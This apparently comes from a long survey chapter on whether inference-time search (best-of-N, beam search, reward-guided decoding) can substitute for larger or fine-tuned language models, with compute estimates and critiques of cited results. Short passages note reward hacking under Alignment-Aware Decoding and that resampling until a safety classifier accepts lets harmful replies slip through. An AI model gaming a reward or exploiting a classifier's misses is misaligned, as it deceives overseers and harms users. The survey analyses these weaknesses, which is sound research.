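Search is most likely to replace a larger model on mathematics and code. Most mathematics problems have one right answer, so researchers can measure accuracy directly instead of relying on a judge model. Some tasks also allow a reliable check during selection, so search can succeed even if only one sample among thousands is correct. For example, a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, reject many faulty programs.

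These experiments test capability, so success in them doesn't show that search makes a small model better aligned. A model that solves equations may still flatter its users or help with a dangerous request. But search has the same two requirements in alignment: the model must generate a good response among its candidates (coverage), and a selector must reliably pick it out. Selection is usually harder in alignment because there is no equivalent of a proof checker for honesty or tact. Coverage can be easier, for example when the good response is a simple refusal.

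### A 6B model against a 175B model

The idea that search can substitute for model size goes back to OpenAI's work on school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 7,500 of them, then had each model generate 100 solutions to every training problem and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those labels. For each test problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest.

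A 6B model with a 6B verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175B model without a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain to a 30-fold increase in model size. But the smaller model used more compute per answer. Assuming 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, generating and scoring 100 samples takes 100 × (12 + 12) = 2,400 GFLOPs per token position, about seven times the 350 for the 175B model. The 175B model also improved with its own verifier, and it needed fewer training problems before the verifier began to help.

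Several later findings already appear in this experiment. Accuracy rose up to about 400 samples and then fell, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Letting the top few solutions vote on the answer helped, and worked best with the top 3 to 5 of 100 samples or about the top 30 of 3,200. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Longer fine-tuning made the generator less suitable for search. Its accuracy on a single sample kept rising, but after the first few passes through the data its solutions grew too alike, so 100 samples became less likely to include a right answer.

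### Equal compute, including training

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked how a developer should spend a fixed amount of compute if pretraining counts as well. Pretraining takes 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, and generation takes 2. Making the model M times larger multiplies both. A developer who keeps the small model can spend the whole difference on search, which multiplies its generation budget by

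k = M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime, without search, divided by the number it was pretrained on. The larger model in the experiment had about 14 times as many parameters, which gives:

| R | Samples the small model can draw per question |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 258 |
| 0.79 | about 63 |
| 22 | about 16 |

Snell and colleagues used a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the small model and tested it on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts. The small model then either searched with a process reward model or, after extra fine-tuning, revised its own answers. The larger model gave one answer to each problem, without search.

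The small model with search generally did better on easy and medium problems, or when R was small, while the larger model usually did better on hard problems, or when R was large. No search method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the problems, as expected when coverage is close to zero.

The first two rows of the table don't apply to someone choosing between two models that already exist, because the pretraining compute is already spent. The budget is then about 14 samples, slightly less than in the last row, where search had an advantage mainly on easy problems. Even this comparison overstates the small model's case, because the formula leaves out the reward model's compute, and Snell and colleagues acknowledge that they also left out the compute for estimating each problem's difficulty.

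The best search method depended on a problem's difficulty, so choosing one required an estimate of that difficulty. Beam search beat best-of-N with few samples but often did worse with many. On the two easiest difficulty levels, beam search's accuracy dropped as the number of samples grew, while best-of-N's did not. Some of beam search's solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. With 16 samples, choosing the method by difficulty came close to the accuracy of best-of-N with 64.

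### A 1B model against a 405B model

The most striking claim about small models comes from Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*. They tested chat models from 0.5B to 72B with process reward models from 1.5B to 72B, usually with budgets of 4 to 256 samples. The problems came from MATH-500, the same 500-problem test set, and from AIME 2024, a much harder set of 30 problems from an American school competition. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

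| System | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B with search | 66.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama 1B with search, 512 samples | 72.2 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3B with search | 75.6 | 30.0 |
| Llama 70B, one answer | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama 405B, one answer | 71.4 | 23.3 |

On MATH-500, the 1B model with search solved four more of the 500 problems than the 405B model, a difference well within sampling error. "Matches" would be a fairer word than "surpasses", and only for MATH-500, because on AIME the 1B model solved three problems and the 405B model solved seven. Search still improved the 1B model's MATH-500 result greatly, since the model solved only 26% of the problems without it. The 3B model's result is stronger, as it solved 21 more problems than the 405B model on MATH-500 and two more on AIME.

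The best search method depended on the base model's size and the problem's difficulty. For models below 7B, best-of-N worked best on easy problems and beam search on harder ones. For models from 7B to 32B, splitting the budget among several independent beam searches worked well on easy and medium problems, while ordinary beam search was better on hard ones. For the 72B model, best-of-N worked best at every difficulty level. Liu and colleagues explain that small models need the reward model to guide each step, while large ones can usually complete the steps without it.

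The reward model mattered just as much. With the 8B Llama model, beam search guided by some of the older reward models did worse than returning the most common answer, but with newer ones from the Skywork and Qwen families it kept improving as the budget grew. A reward model scores solutions less accurately when they come from a different model than the one that produced its training data, and beam search uses those inaccurate scores at every step. This mismatch may also have contributed to AdaSearch's uneven results in mathematics. The reward model also affected the amount of text generated. At the same nominal budget, search generated nearly twice as many tokens with one reward model as with another from the same developer.

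Liu and colleagues define their strategy as the settings that give the highest accuracy for a given model, reward model and problem. Finding those settings requires the correct answers, which a user with a new problem doesn't have. Snell and colleagues reduced this difficulty by choosing settings on one half of the test problems and measuring accuracy on the other.

### What the small model's compute leaves out

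The comparison of compute covers the 3B model, not the 1B model in the title:

| FLOPs | Pretraining | Inference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B with search | 1.62 × 10²³ | 3.07 × 10¹⁷ | 1.62 × 10²³ |
| Llama 405B, one answer | 3.65 × 10²⁵ | 4.25 × 10¹⁷ | 3.65 × 10²⁵ |

The 3B model's total compute is 225 times smaller than the larger model's, but almost all of that difference comes from pretraining. Inference accounts for less than two millionths of either total, and the 3B model uses only 28% less compute for it.

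Its inference figure also appears to leave out the reward model's compute. A 3B model alone would use 3.07 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to generate 256 solutions of 400 tokens to each of 500 problems. If a 7B reward model processed all those tokens, inference compute would rise to about 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, 2.4 times the 405B model's. With a 72B reward model, it would be 18 times the 405B model's.

The same calculation gives a worse result for the 1B model. Its 512 samples need 1,024 GFLOPs per token position before any scoring, compared with 810 for the 405B model. Scoring them with a 7B reward model would raise the total to 8,192 GFLOPs, about ten times what the 405B model needs.

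A simpler alternative to the 1B system is to use a 7B model directly. The strongest 7B reward models in the study are versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, so anyone who can run one of them can also run that model. With one answer per problem and no search, it solves 79.8% of MATH-500, which is better than the 1B model does with 512 samples, and it needs far less compute. On AIME it solves only 13.3%, so this alternative doesn't work on every benchmark.

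Some of the Qwen scores may reflect memorised test problems. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gave models the first 80% of each problem's text and had them complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer on 58% of MATH-500 problems, but on none from the newer AIME 2025 set. A small Llama model reached the right answer on 3% of MATH-500 problems. Memorisation is therefore less likely to have affected the Llama generators in the headline comparison, but a reward model built from Qwen could identify right answers better on MATH-500 than on new problems.

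The gains from search were smaller for larger models. On MATH-500, search added 40 percentage points for the 1B Llama model and 8 for the 72B Qwen model. With search, the Qwen models from 7B to 72B all scored between 90.6% and 91.8%, although memorised problems and scores close to the ceiling could both hide differences in ability.

### Finding a right answer and recognising it

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage and selection separately by sampling up to 10,000 answers per problem. Here coverage means the share of problems for which at least one sample is right. On 128 problems from MATH, an 8B Llama 3 chat model produced these results:

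| | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 82.9% | 98.4% |
| Best selection method | 40.5% | 41.4% |

The selection methods were majority voting, best-of-N with an 8B reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. With 100 times as many samples, nearly every problem had at least one correct answer among its samples, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose by less than one percentage point. The additional correct answers were too rare to win a vote, and the reward model did not reliably rank them first.

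Better reward models have since narrowed this gap. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, search raised the score of an 8B Llama 3.1 model on MATH-500 from 49.8% to 80.6%. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the model version and the set of problems differ, but the improvement is much too large to come from those differences alone.

High coverage can also overstate what a model can do. Pythia-160M, a tiny model with no math training beyond its general pretraining, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. Only the final answer counted, and many answers are small whole numbers that a model can guess. Luck seems to matter less for the 8B model. Brown and colleagues read 105 of its solutions to school problems that reached the right answer, and over 90% used valid reasoning. Guessing doesn't work in competitive programming, and none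 of the eight Pythia models solved a single problem there in 10,000 attempts.

With equal compute, the 8B Llama model had higher coverage than the 70B one on school mathematics, competition mathematics and formal proofs, but the 70B model was almost always the better choice for competitive programming. For formal proofs, the proof checker picks out any valid proof, so the user gets one whenever the model produces one. For the other mathematics problems, the 8B model's higher coverage helps only if someone can recognise its right answers.

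Software lies in between. On a benchmark of real bug reports, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. But an attempt counted as a success if it passed the benchmark's tests, and a developer with a new bug may not have tests that good. For 11.3% of the problems, the tests could also give different results for the same program.

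### When the check accepts wrong answers

Suppose a model writes a correct program 10% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. Of 100 programs, 10 correct and 4.5 wrong ones pass on average. If the model keeps sampling until a program passes, that program is correct 69% of the time, and allowing more samples doesn't raise that figure. A model that is right 75% of the time would do better with a single unchecked program. With the same tests, a model that is right 60% of the time would reach 97%, so the errors in the tests hurt the weaker model more.

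In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took at least 200 samples per task from each model on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They used HumanEval's unit tests to accept or reject programs, and a much more thorough set of tests to decide which were correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the unit tests but failed the thorough ones. For several of these models, accuracy with unlimited attempts was still lower than GPT-4o's with one. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor unit tests, so better tests would reduce it.

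They then gave 1 point for a correct program, 0 for giving up, and a penalty of between 0 and 8 points for a wrong program that passed. Even when computation did not count against the score, the best number of attempts was often below 10. Tasks that take many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard tasks a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program is larger than the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts for a weak model can be zero. In the example above, if the penalty is 4 points, each accepted program loses 0.55 points on average, so the user would do better with no program.

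This way of counting suits safety better than plain accuracy does, because a harmful reply that a classifier accepts can do more damage than a good reply does good, and a chatbot can always decline. Resampling until a safety classifier accepts the answer has the same weakness as resampling until unit tests pass. More attempts on a difficult request give the model more chances to produce a harmful reply that the classifier misses.

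### Voting without a reward model

For tasks with short final answers, a simpler method is majority voting, which samples several solutions and returns the most common answer. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, December 2025) compared it with other methods that need no reward model. Eight open models generated over 30 billion tokens on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. When compute was plentiful, majority voting was the safest choice for every kind of model, though it wasn't the best in every comparison.

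With Qwen3-235B, beam search solved 33% of the AIME 2024 problems, while a vote among eight answers solved 83%. This beam search kept the text with the highest probability under the base model, so the result shows that a model's own probabilities can be a poor guide to which solution is right. It isn't evidence against beam search guided by a good reward model.

Ahmed and Elafifi's results on open-ended requests suggest that voting is of little use for alignment. Two good replies to a distressed user won't share a final answer that a program can count.

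### Models that reason at length

The experiments so far mostly compare search with a larger model that answers directly. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, use extra inference compute differently. They are trained, often with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write out long reasoning in which they can try an approach, check it and go back before they answer. They do some of what search does, but within one response instead of across many, and they don't need a reward model at inference time.

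In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues tested nine models on eight kinds of task to see whether ordinary models could match reasoning models if a perfect selector chose among their samples. On GPQA (graduate-level science questions), at least one of five answers from GPT-4o was right 74.2% of the time, close to the best reasoning model's average of 77.7%. On 3SAT, a type of logic puzzle, GPT-4o reached 35.1% by the same measure, while the best reasoning model averaged 96.1%. The gaps were also large in competition mathematics and route planning.

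The result on GPQA is weaker than it looks, because each question has four options and five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time. The other task with a narrow gap, a test of spatial reasoning, is also multiple choice. When the model had to produce its own answer, five samples and a perfect selector usually fell well short of a trained reasoning model. With up to 50 times as many calls, ordinary models approached the reasoning models on some tasks, but the gains were smaller on the hardest problems.

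Reasoning training can also let a small model beat larger ones that answer directly. Tu and colleagues tested many models under the same conditions, averaging each model's score over 32 separate answers per problem. The reasoning models wrote much longer answers, so compute was not equal. The table adds an estimate of the compute per answer, based on the 2-FLOPs rule and the reported median answer lengths. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

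| Model | Score | Tokens per answer | Trillion FLOPs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 41.1 | 834 | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 49.0 | 3,859 | 62 |
| Nemotron 1.5B, reasoning | 61.7 | 6,685 | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 75.0 | 10,536 | 84 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 77.0 | 10,949 | 175 |

The 1.5B model beats the 14B one by 20 points with slightly less compute, and beats the 8B model without reasoning with about a third of the compute. It also leads the 8B model on AIME 2025, by 32.9 to 20.2, so memorised problems are unlikely to explain the gap. However, the compute estimate favours models with long answers because it leaves out the work of reading the attention cache, which Sadhukhan and colleagues found to be the largest share of the work in long outputs. When the 8B model also reasons, it scores 15 points higher than the 1.5B model.

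A comparison by Liu and colleagues puts search and reasoning training side by side, using 7B models from the Qwen2.5 family:

| System | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, one answer | 76.8 | 13.3 |
| Reinforcement learning (SimpleRL) | 82.4 | 26.7 |
| Search with a 7B reward model | 88.0 | 33.3 |
| Search with a 72B reward model | 91.0 | 36.7 |
| Training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 92.4 | 63.3 |
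| Training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, plus search | 95.2 | 83.3 |

Search did better than this form of reinforcement learning. On the easier test, it came close to the model trained on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, but it solved far fewer of the AIME problems. Adding search to that trained model raised its AIME score by 20 points, or six problems. The combined system slightly outscored DeepSeek-R1 on AIME, at 83.3 to 79.8, a difference of one problem. Liu and colleagues report that it used far less total compute than DeepSeek-R1, but their figure for the combined system doesn't include training DeepSeek-R1, whose solutions the small model learned from.

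Higher scores in mathematics can come with less reliable answers to factual questions. On one set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that the 14B Qwen chat model left 1,136 unanswered, while a version trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning left only 103. On the questions that all the compared models of this size attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0%, and the trained model's stated confidence matched its accuracy less well. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions changed similarly. DeepSeek's own models, which are far larger, also left fewer questions unanswered after reasoning training, but their accuracy on shared questions rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, and their stated confidence matched their accuracy better.

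## Experiments comparing search with fine-tuning

When search and fine-tuning start from the same model, differences in size and pretraining can't explain which one does better. But the result can still depend on how well the baseline was fine-tuned. A limited training run, like the DPO runs that Quamar and colleagues compared with AdaSearch, can make search look better than it is.

### DARWIN against preference training

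Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Time Alignment with Reward-Guided Tree Search*, introduced DARWIN, which searches over versions of the prompt as well as over answers. It works in cycles:

1. The base model rewrites the prompt in five ways, for instance by adding detail, and starts an answer to each version.
2. Every 40 tokens, an 8B reward model scores the partial answers against the original prompt. The program keeps the best three and replaces the others with copies of those three.
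3. When the answers are complete, the program saves the rewritten prompts that most often led to a top-three answer, provided they did better than the prompt they came from. The next cycle rewrites one of the saved prompts.

Scoring answers against the original prompt keeps the search on topic. If a request for a story about cats turned into one about dogs, the resulting answers would score badly. Three cycles produce 15 answers, or 30 with two answers per prompt.

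Hung and colleagues tested DARWIN on two chat models and compared it with the same models after preference training with DPO or alternatives such as KTO and SimPO. They used AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with stored GPT-4 answers, and MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions in multi-turn conversations. The length-controlled (LC) win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

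| | Llama-3-8B, LC win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, LC win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 26.0 | 25.3 | 8.1 | 17.1 | 14.7 | 7.5 |
| Best-of-15 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 8.7 | 25.4 | 22.9 | 7.9 |
| DARWIN, 30 answers | 33.1 | 35.6 | 8.3 | 26.8 | 24.8 | 8.0 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 31.8 | 8.2 | 24.5 | 23.6 | 7.7 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 8.0 | 26.8 | 24.9 | 7.6 |
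| SimPO | 44.7 | 40.5 | 8.0 | 32.1 | 34.8 | 7.6 |

Hung and colleagues call this performance comparable to that of preference-tuned models. That is fair for Mistral, where DARWIN ties with DPO, although SimPO beats both. For Llama, DARWIN is 7 points behind DPO and nearly 12 behind SimPO on the length-controlled measure. Search scores higher than preference tuning on MT-Bench, but preference training barely changes scores on that benchmark. The DPO and SimPO versions of Llama score slightly below the model they started from, and plain best-of-15 beats DARWIN.

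The scores for the fine-tuned models come from the paper that introduced SimPO. When Hung and colleagues ran the Llama versions themselves, the raw win rates were lower, at 36.4% for DPO and 36.9% for SimPO. DARWIN's 35.6% differs from both by less than the sampling error of about 3 points. But its answers averaged 2,171 characters, compared with just over 1,800 for the fine-tuned models, and longer answers tend to raise the raw win rate.

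DARWIN is also slow. On one data-centre GPU, three cycles with 15 answers took 85 seconds per question, while best-of-15 took 18.5 seconds. Each partial answer belongs to a different version of the prompt, so the program has to recompute the attention cache after every replacement. The results depend heavily on the reward model. With a 2B reward model instead of the 8B one, a single cycle of DARWIN lowered Llama's length-controlled win rate from 26.0% without search to 21.2%.

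Applying DARWIN to the preference-tuned Llama models worked better than either method alone. The raw win rate rose by about 14 points, to 50.6%, for both the DPO and SimPO versions.

### Alignment-Aware Decoding

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in how DPO models generate text. DPO's target distribution is a reweighting of the base model's, so an answer can be likely just because the base model already favoured it. In the ankle example with β = 2, the most likely answer under the target distribution is "See how it feels in the morning", at 34%, although two other answers score higher.

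Their method, AAD, divides that influence out. At each position the program runs both the DPO model and the SFT model it was trained from, and gives every candidate token v the score

score(v) = log DPO(v | text so far) − log SFT(v | text so far).

AAD discards any token whose probability under the DPO model is less than a tenth of the most probable token's, then picks the remaining token with the highest score. Suppose the DPO model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 20% and 0.1%, and the SFT model gives them 60%, 5% and 0.001%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, picks the first. AAD discards the third because its probability is below the 5% cutoff, even though DPO training made it 100 times as probable. It then picks the second, which DPO training made four times as probable.

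Dividing out the base model also removes a safeguard. In the ankle example, only the reward would remain, and the long answer with the made-up statistic has the highest reward. The filter limits this kind of reward hacking but can't rule it out.

The best-known results come from OLMo-2, a family of open models whose developers trained all the weights on a large mixture of preference data. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on AlpacaEval, AAD beat greedy decoding from the same DPO model in 71.5% of comparisons at 7B and 75.2% at 13B. AAD runs two models for every token, which doubles the compute. Against best-of-2, which uses about the same amount of compute, AAD won about 65% of comparisons at both sizes. On a single GPU, AAD generates text at roughly half the speed of greedy decoding.

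Berdoz and colleagues also collected 502 judgements from 40 people, who compared answers from a 3B Llama model trained on the Skywork preference dataset. They preferred AAD to greedy decoding from the DPO model 58.7% of the time. If the judgements were spread evenly over the four rival methods, this comparison had about 125, giving a margin of error of about 9 points, so the result is barely distinguishable from chance. GPT-4 preferred AAD in 76% of comparisons for a 3B model trained on the same dataset, which suggests that automatic judging overstates the gain.

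People preferred AAD to best-of-2 more clearly (73.5%). Overall, they ranked best-of-2 below greedy decoding, whereas the reward model used for evaluation had ranked it above. Best-of-2 needs random samples, and with a small model the randomness may lower quality more than choosing between two answers raises it.

AAD is search only in the loose sense that token-by-token guidance is, because it follows a single path and never compares complete answers. It also can't work without fine-tuning, because the two models it uses would be identical and every score would be zero. The results are therefore poor evidence that a developer can skip DPO, but better evidence that greedy decoding leaves part of DPO's effect unused. When Berdoz and colleagues retrained a model on AAD's answers, it improved under greedy decoding too, so some of that effect can be trained into the weights, though a second round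 made the model worse. AAD gave mixed results on models trained with PPO, so it may not carry over to other kinds of preference training.

### How strong the fine-tuned baselines were

OLMo-2 is a demanding baseline. The other AAD experiments used weaker baselines, trained with DPO on only 10% of each preference dataset and with LoRA instead of full training. The LoRA rank of 64 limits the changes training can make to each weight matrix. The learning rate of 10⁻⁶ is normal for DPO with full training but low for LoRA. On HH-RLHF, this training raised the 3B Llama model's average reward only from −1.89 to −1.83.

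Berdoz and colleagues repeated the experiment with full training on the same amount of data. The table gives average rewards for the 3B model, with AAD's win rate over greedy DPO in the last two columns.

| Dataset | LoRA, greedy | LoRA, AAD | Full, greedy | Full, AAD | AAD wins, LoRA | AAD wins, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.68 | 2.21 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 86% | 70% |
| Argilla | 2.48 | 5.64 | 3.64 | 5.25 | 86% | 79% |
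| OpenRLHF | 4.54 | 7.28 | 4.91 | 6.26 | 88% | 73% |
| HH-RLHF | −1.83 | −0.97 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 61% | 54% |
| Skywork | 8.45 | 13.71 | 11.5 | 13.4 | 72% | 61% |
| Nectar | 1.45 | 3.63 | 2.46 | 3.45 | 98% | 89% |

AAD's lead is smaller on every dataset with full training than with LoRA. Berdoz and colleagues expected this because full training puts more of the preference signal into the weights. On HH-RLHF, full training with greedy decoding beat AAD on the LoRA model by a wide margin. From the LoRA results alone, a reader would credit the decoding method with gains that better training could also provide.

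The small training sets seem to matter less. With full training on Skywork, AAD's win rate over best-of-2 rose from 51% with 1% of the data to 75% with all of it. The choice of β may have mattered slightly. The main DPO runs used β = 0.1, but 0.05 worked better in a test on Argilla, and the higher values hurt greedy decoding more than they hurt AAD.

The choice of judge had a larger effect. On four of the datasets, the reward model that graded the answers came from the same preference data as the DPO model. On Skywork and Nectar, Berdoz and colleagues graded with public reward models, but those too had learned from the dataset in question. For these two datasets they also had GPT-4 compare answers to the AlpacaEval prompts. The figures are AAD's win rates over greedy DPO:

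| Model | Skywork, reward model | Skywork, GPT-4 | Nectar, reward model | Nectar, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 72% | 76% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama 8B | 78% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
| Qwen 0.6B | 66% | 73% | 84% | 44% |
| Qwen 4B | 74% | 75% | 85% | 54% |

The two judges agree on Skywork, but on Nectar the smallest model wins overwhelmingly when judged by the reward model and loses when judged by GPT-4. AAD is designed to maximise the preferences that DPO learned, so a judge that learned the same preferences will give it higher scores even when its answers are no better by another standard.

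DARWIN, by contrast, used baselines from researchers who were studying preference training and had good reason to train them well. Its judge was GPT-4, which played no part in the search. Search did worst in that comparison, at least for Llama.

### Checking answers or imitating them

Fine-tuning can train a model to imitate good solutions or to learn from a check on its own attempts. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that verifier-based methods, which use such a check and include both reinforcement learning and search, make better use of long answers and additional training data than supervised fine-tuning on an expert's correct solutions. The expert may be a person, a larger model or a search that someone has written out as one long text. Their result therefore favours some kinds of fine-tuning as much as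 it favours search.

In their proof, the model has a budget of H tokens per problem and earns one point for every token from the moment it reaches the right answer. Solving a problem after 300 of 1,000 tokens earns about 700 points. The imitation method gets n expert solutions, and the verifier-based method gets n of the base model's own attempts with their rewards. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the worst-case shortfalls are

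imitation: H / √n

verification: H / n.

If n grows in proportion to H, the shortfall from imitation grows with √H while the other shortfall stays constant. When H and n are both 10,000, the formulas give shortfalls of 100 points and 1 point, or 1% and 0.01% of the maximum of 10,000. As H grows, the difference between the two shrinks as a share of the maximum.

The result depends on three conditions:

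- For a given problem, the base model's solutions must earn widely varying rewards, for instance because some are much longer than others. Setlur and colleagues call this heterogeneity. An imitator then has to copy many different styles of solution, including slow ones.
- The base model must have a reasonable chance of producing a solution with an above-average reward, a property they call anti-concentration. Otherwise the check finds nothing worth reinforcing.
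- The expert's solutions must be fairly close to what the base model could produce.

If the base model's solutions are all much alike, imitation works well.

Setlur and colleagues tested the argument on mathematics. Simple best-of-N did better than S1, a 32B model trained on examples of long reasoning, over a range of token budgets. In experiments with 3B and 8B Llama models, they controlled how much the base model's solutions varied. Imitation did worse when the solutions varied more, and its disadvantage grew with the token budget. The pretrained models they examined met the first two conditions. Somerstep and colleagues had also found cases where varied demonstrations favour best-of-N.

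The third condition explains an apparent counterexample. In the 7B comparison by Liu and colleagues, the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved far more AIME problems than search did. That model was imitating an expert far more capable than the small model was by itself, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer search when such an expert is available to copy.

### A small tuned model that guides a large one

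Search can also use small models to guide a large one whose weights stay frozen. Training all the weights of a 70B model usually takes over a terabyte of GPU memory, compared with about 140 GB to run it. Users of a commercial model often have no access to its weights.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, use a small model in two versions, one from before preference training and one from after. The large model writes candidate text y for a prompt x, and the small pair scores it:

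score(y) = log tuned(y | x) − log untuned(y | x)

If preference training made a sentence four times as probable, the sentence scores log 4, or about 1.4. AAD uses the same ratio, but here it comes from a different, smaller model. By the DPO formula, the score equals the reward the small model learned, up to a scale factor and an amount that depends only on the prompt. The score is a sum over tokens, so the program can compute it for unfinished text. In theory, the running total estimates how good the completed answer will be, which a reward model trained only on complete answers can't be relied on to do.

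The program uses this score in a beam search. In the standard setting, it keeps four partial answers, and the large model continues each in four ways, in blocks of five tokens. The small models take plain text as input, so they can guide a large model that has a different vocabulary or is available only through a paid service. For GPT-3.5, Zhou and colleagues lengthened the blocks to 100 tokens because the service has to process the whole text again for every request.

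On AlpacaEval 2.0, guidance from 7B models raised the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and from 16.0% to 20.1% for GPT-3.5. The gains are modest, but the 7B models win only about 10% of comparisons by themselves, so a model can evidently help to choose between answers that are better than any it would write. Best-of-N sampling, using the same score to rank answers, gave little or no improvement.

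Zhou and colleagues couldn't compare these results with directly fine-tuned large models, because they had downloaded the pairs of small models and couldn't reproduce their training. They made that comparison only on film reviews and summaries, using a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to guide the search. On summaries, search nearly matched direct fine-tuning. The reward model that had generated the training preferences also scored the outputs, and this scoring favoured both methods over any that hadn't learned from that model.

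*W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the scoring method but uses Monte Carlo tree search. In each round, the program picks a promising partial answer, the large model extends it in several ways, and the pair of small models scores the extensions. The program passes the best score back up the branch, which makes it more likely to return there. It explores more widely where the large model is uncertain about the next token. On summaries, the method raised Llama-3-8B's reward score from 1.57 to 2.19, while the beam search by Zhou and colleagues reached 1.89.

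Ding and colleagues also trained five of the guided models directly with DPO to write positive film reviews, and DPO scored higher than search on four of them. The margins were small. Llama-3-8B, for example, scored 2.25 with neither method, 4.78 with search and 4.82 with DPO. The search figures are the best of three settings, so they slightly overstate how well search does. Writing positive reviews is also an easy task, since the small GPT-2 guide scored 4.09 by itself.

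Search takes less compute than fine-tuning the large model only at first. With 16 candidates, a 70B model needs 2,240 GFLOPs per token position for generation, and a pair of 7B guides needs another 448 for scoring. Together, that is 19 times the compute needed to generate a single answer. DPO takes about 8 FLOPs per parameter per token, including 2 for the frozen copy of the model, so training the 70B model on 60 million tokens takes 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The extra compute for search reaches that amount after about 26,000 answers of 500 tokens. Ding and colleagues argue that their method takes little compute because the large model runs only once per round, but the model must run once for each token in a block.

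### Adding a behaviour and changing the objective

Ding and colleagues' experiments on instruction following allow a comparison that they don't draw themselves, between a model with search and the same model after its developers' fine-tuning. A pair of 1B Llama models guided the search, and a separate reward model scored the answers:

| Model | No search | With W2S-AlignTree | Developers' fine-tuned version, no search |
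|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.68 | −0.10 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.75 | −0.50 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 1.33 | 1.45 |
| Tulu-2-7B | −0.13 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Search closed only part of the gap with the fine-tuned versions for the first three models, which had no chat training, and less than half of it for the two Llama models. The 1B guide scored 0.64 by itself, so a user would have done better to ask it directly. Search did better than fine-tuning for Tulu-2-7B, which had already learned to follow instructions through SFT and whose fine-tuned version adds only DPO. Scoring with a second reward model gave the same winner in all four rows.

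Coverage predicts this pattern, since a pretrained model gives search few helpful answers to choose from. Once fine-tuning has taught the model to answer helpfully, choosing among its answers can improve the results as much as another round of preference training. The comparison favors fine-tuning in one respect, since the developers fine-tuned with far more data and computing power than the search used.

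Search makes it much easier to change the objective than fine-tuning does. Zhou and colleagues used the same two pairs of 7B models to guide Llama-2, Llama-3 and GPT-3.5, and could swap the pairs without training anything. A developer could keep one large model and load a different small guide for each group of users. The new guide still has to be good enough for the model it guides. When Ding and colleagues replaced the 1B Llama pair with a 0.5B Qwen pair, search lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 1.45 to 1.14.

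## Experiments on the quality of the reward model

Search with a poor reward model can give worse results than no search. For example, the 0.5B Qwen guides lowered a 7B model's score. To measure how much the reward model matters, researchers need to know the true quality of far more responses than they could pay people to judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a larger reward model in place of human judges, and later studies have copied this design.

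### A large reward model in place of people

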